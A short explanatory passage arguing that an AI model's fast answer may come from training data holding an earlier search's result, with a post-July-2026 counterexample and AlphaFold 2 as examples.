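A quick answer doesn't prove that a question was easy. A model trained after July 2026 may recite the counterexample without any search because its training data contain the result of an earlier search. AlphaFold 2's answers likewise depend on decades of laboratory work and a long series of weight updates. Training can replace later search when future questions resemble past ones, but nobody knows beforehand how closely an open problem will resemble them.
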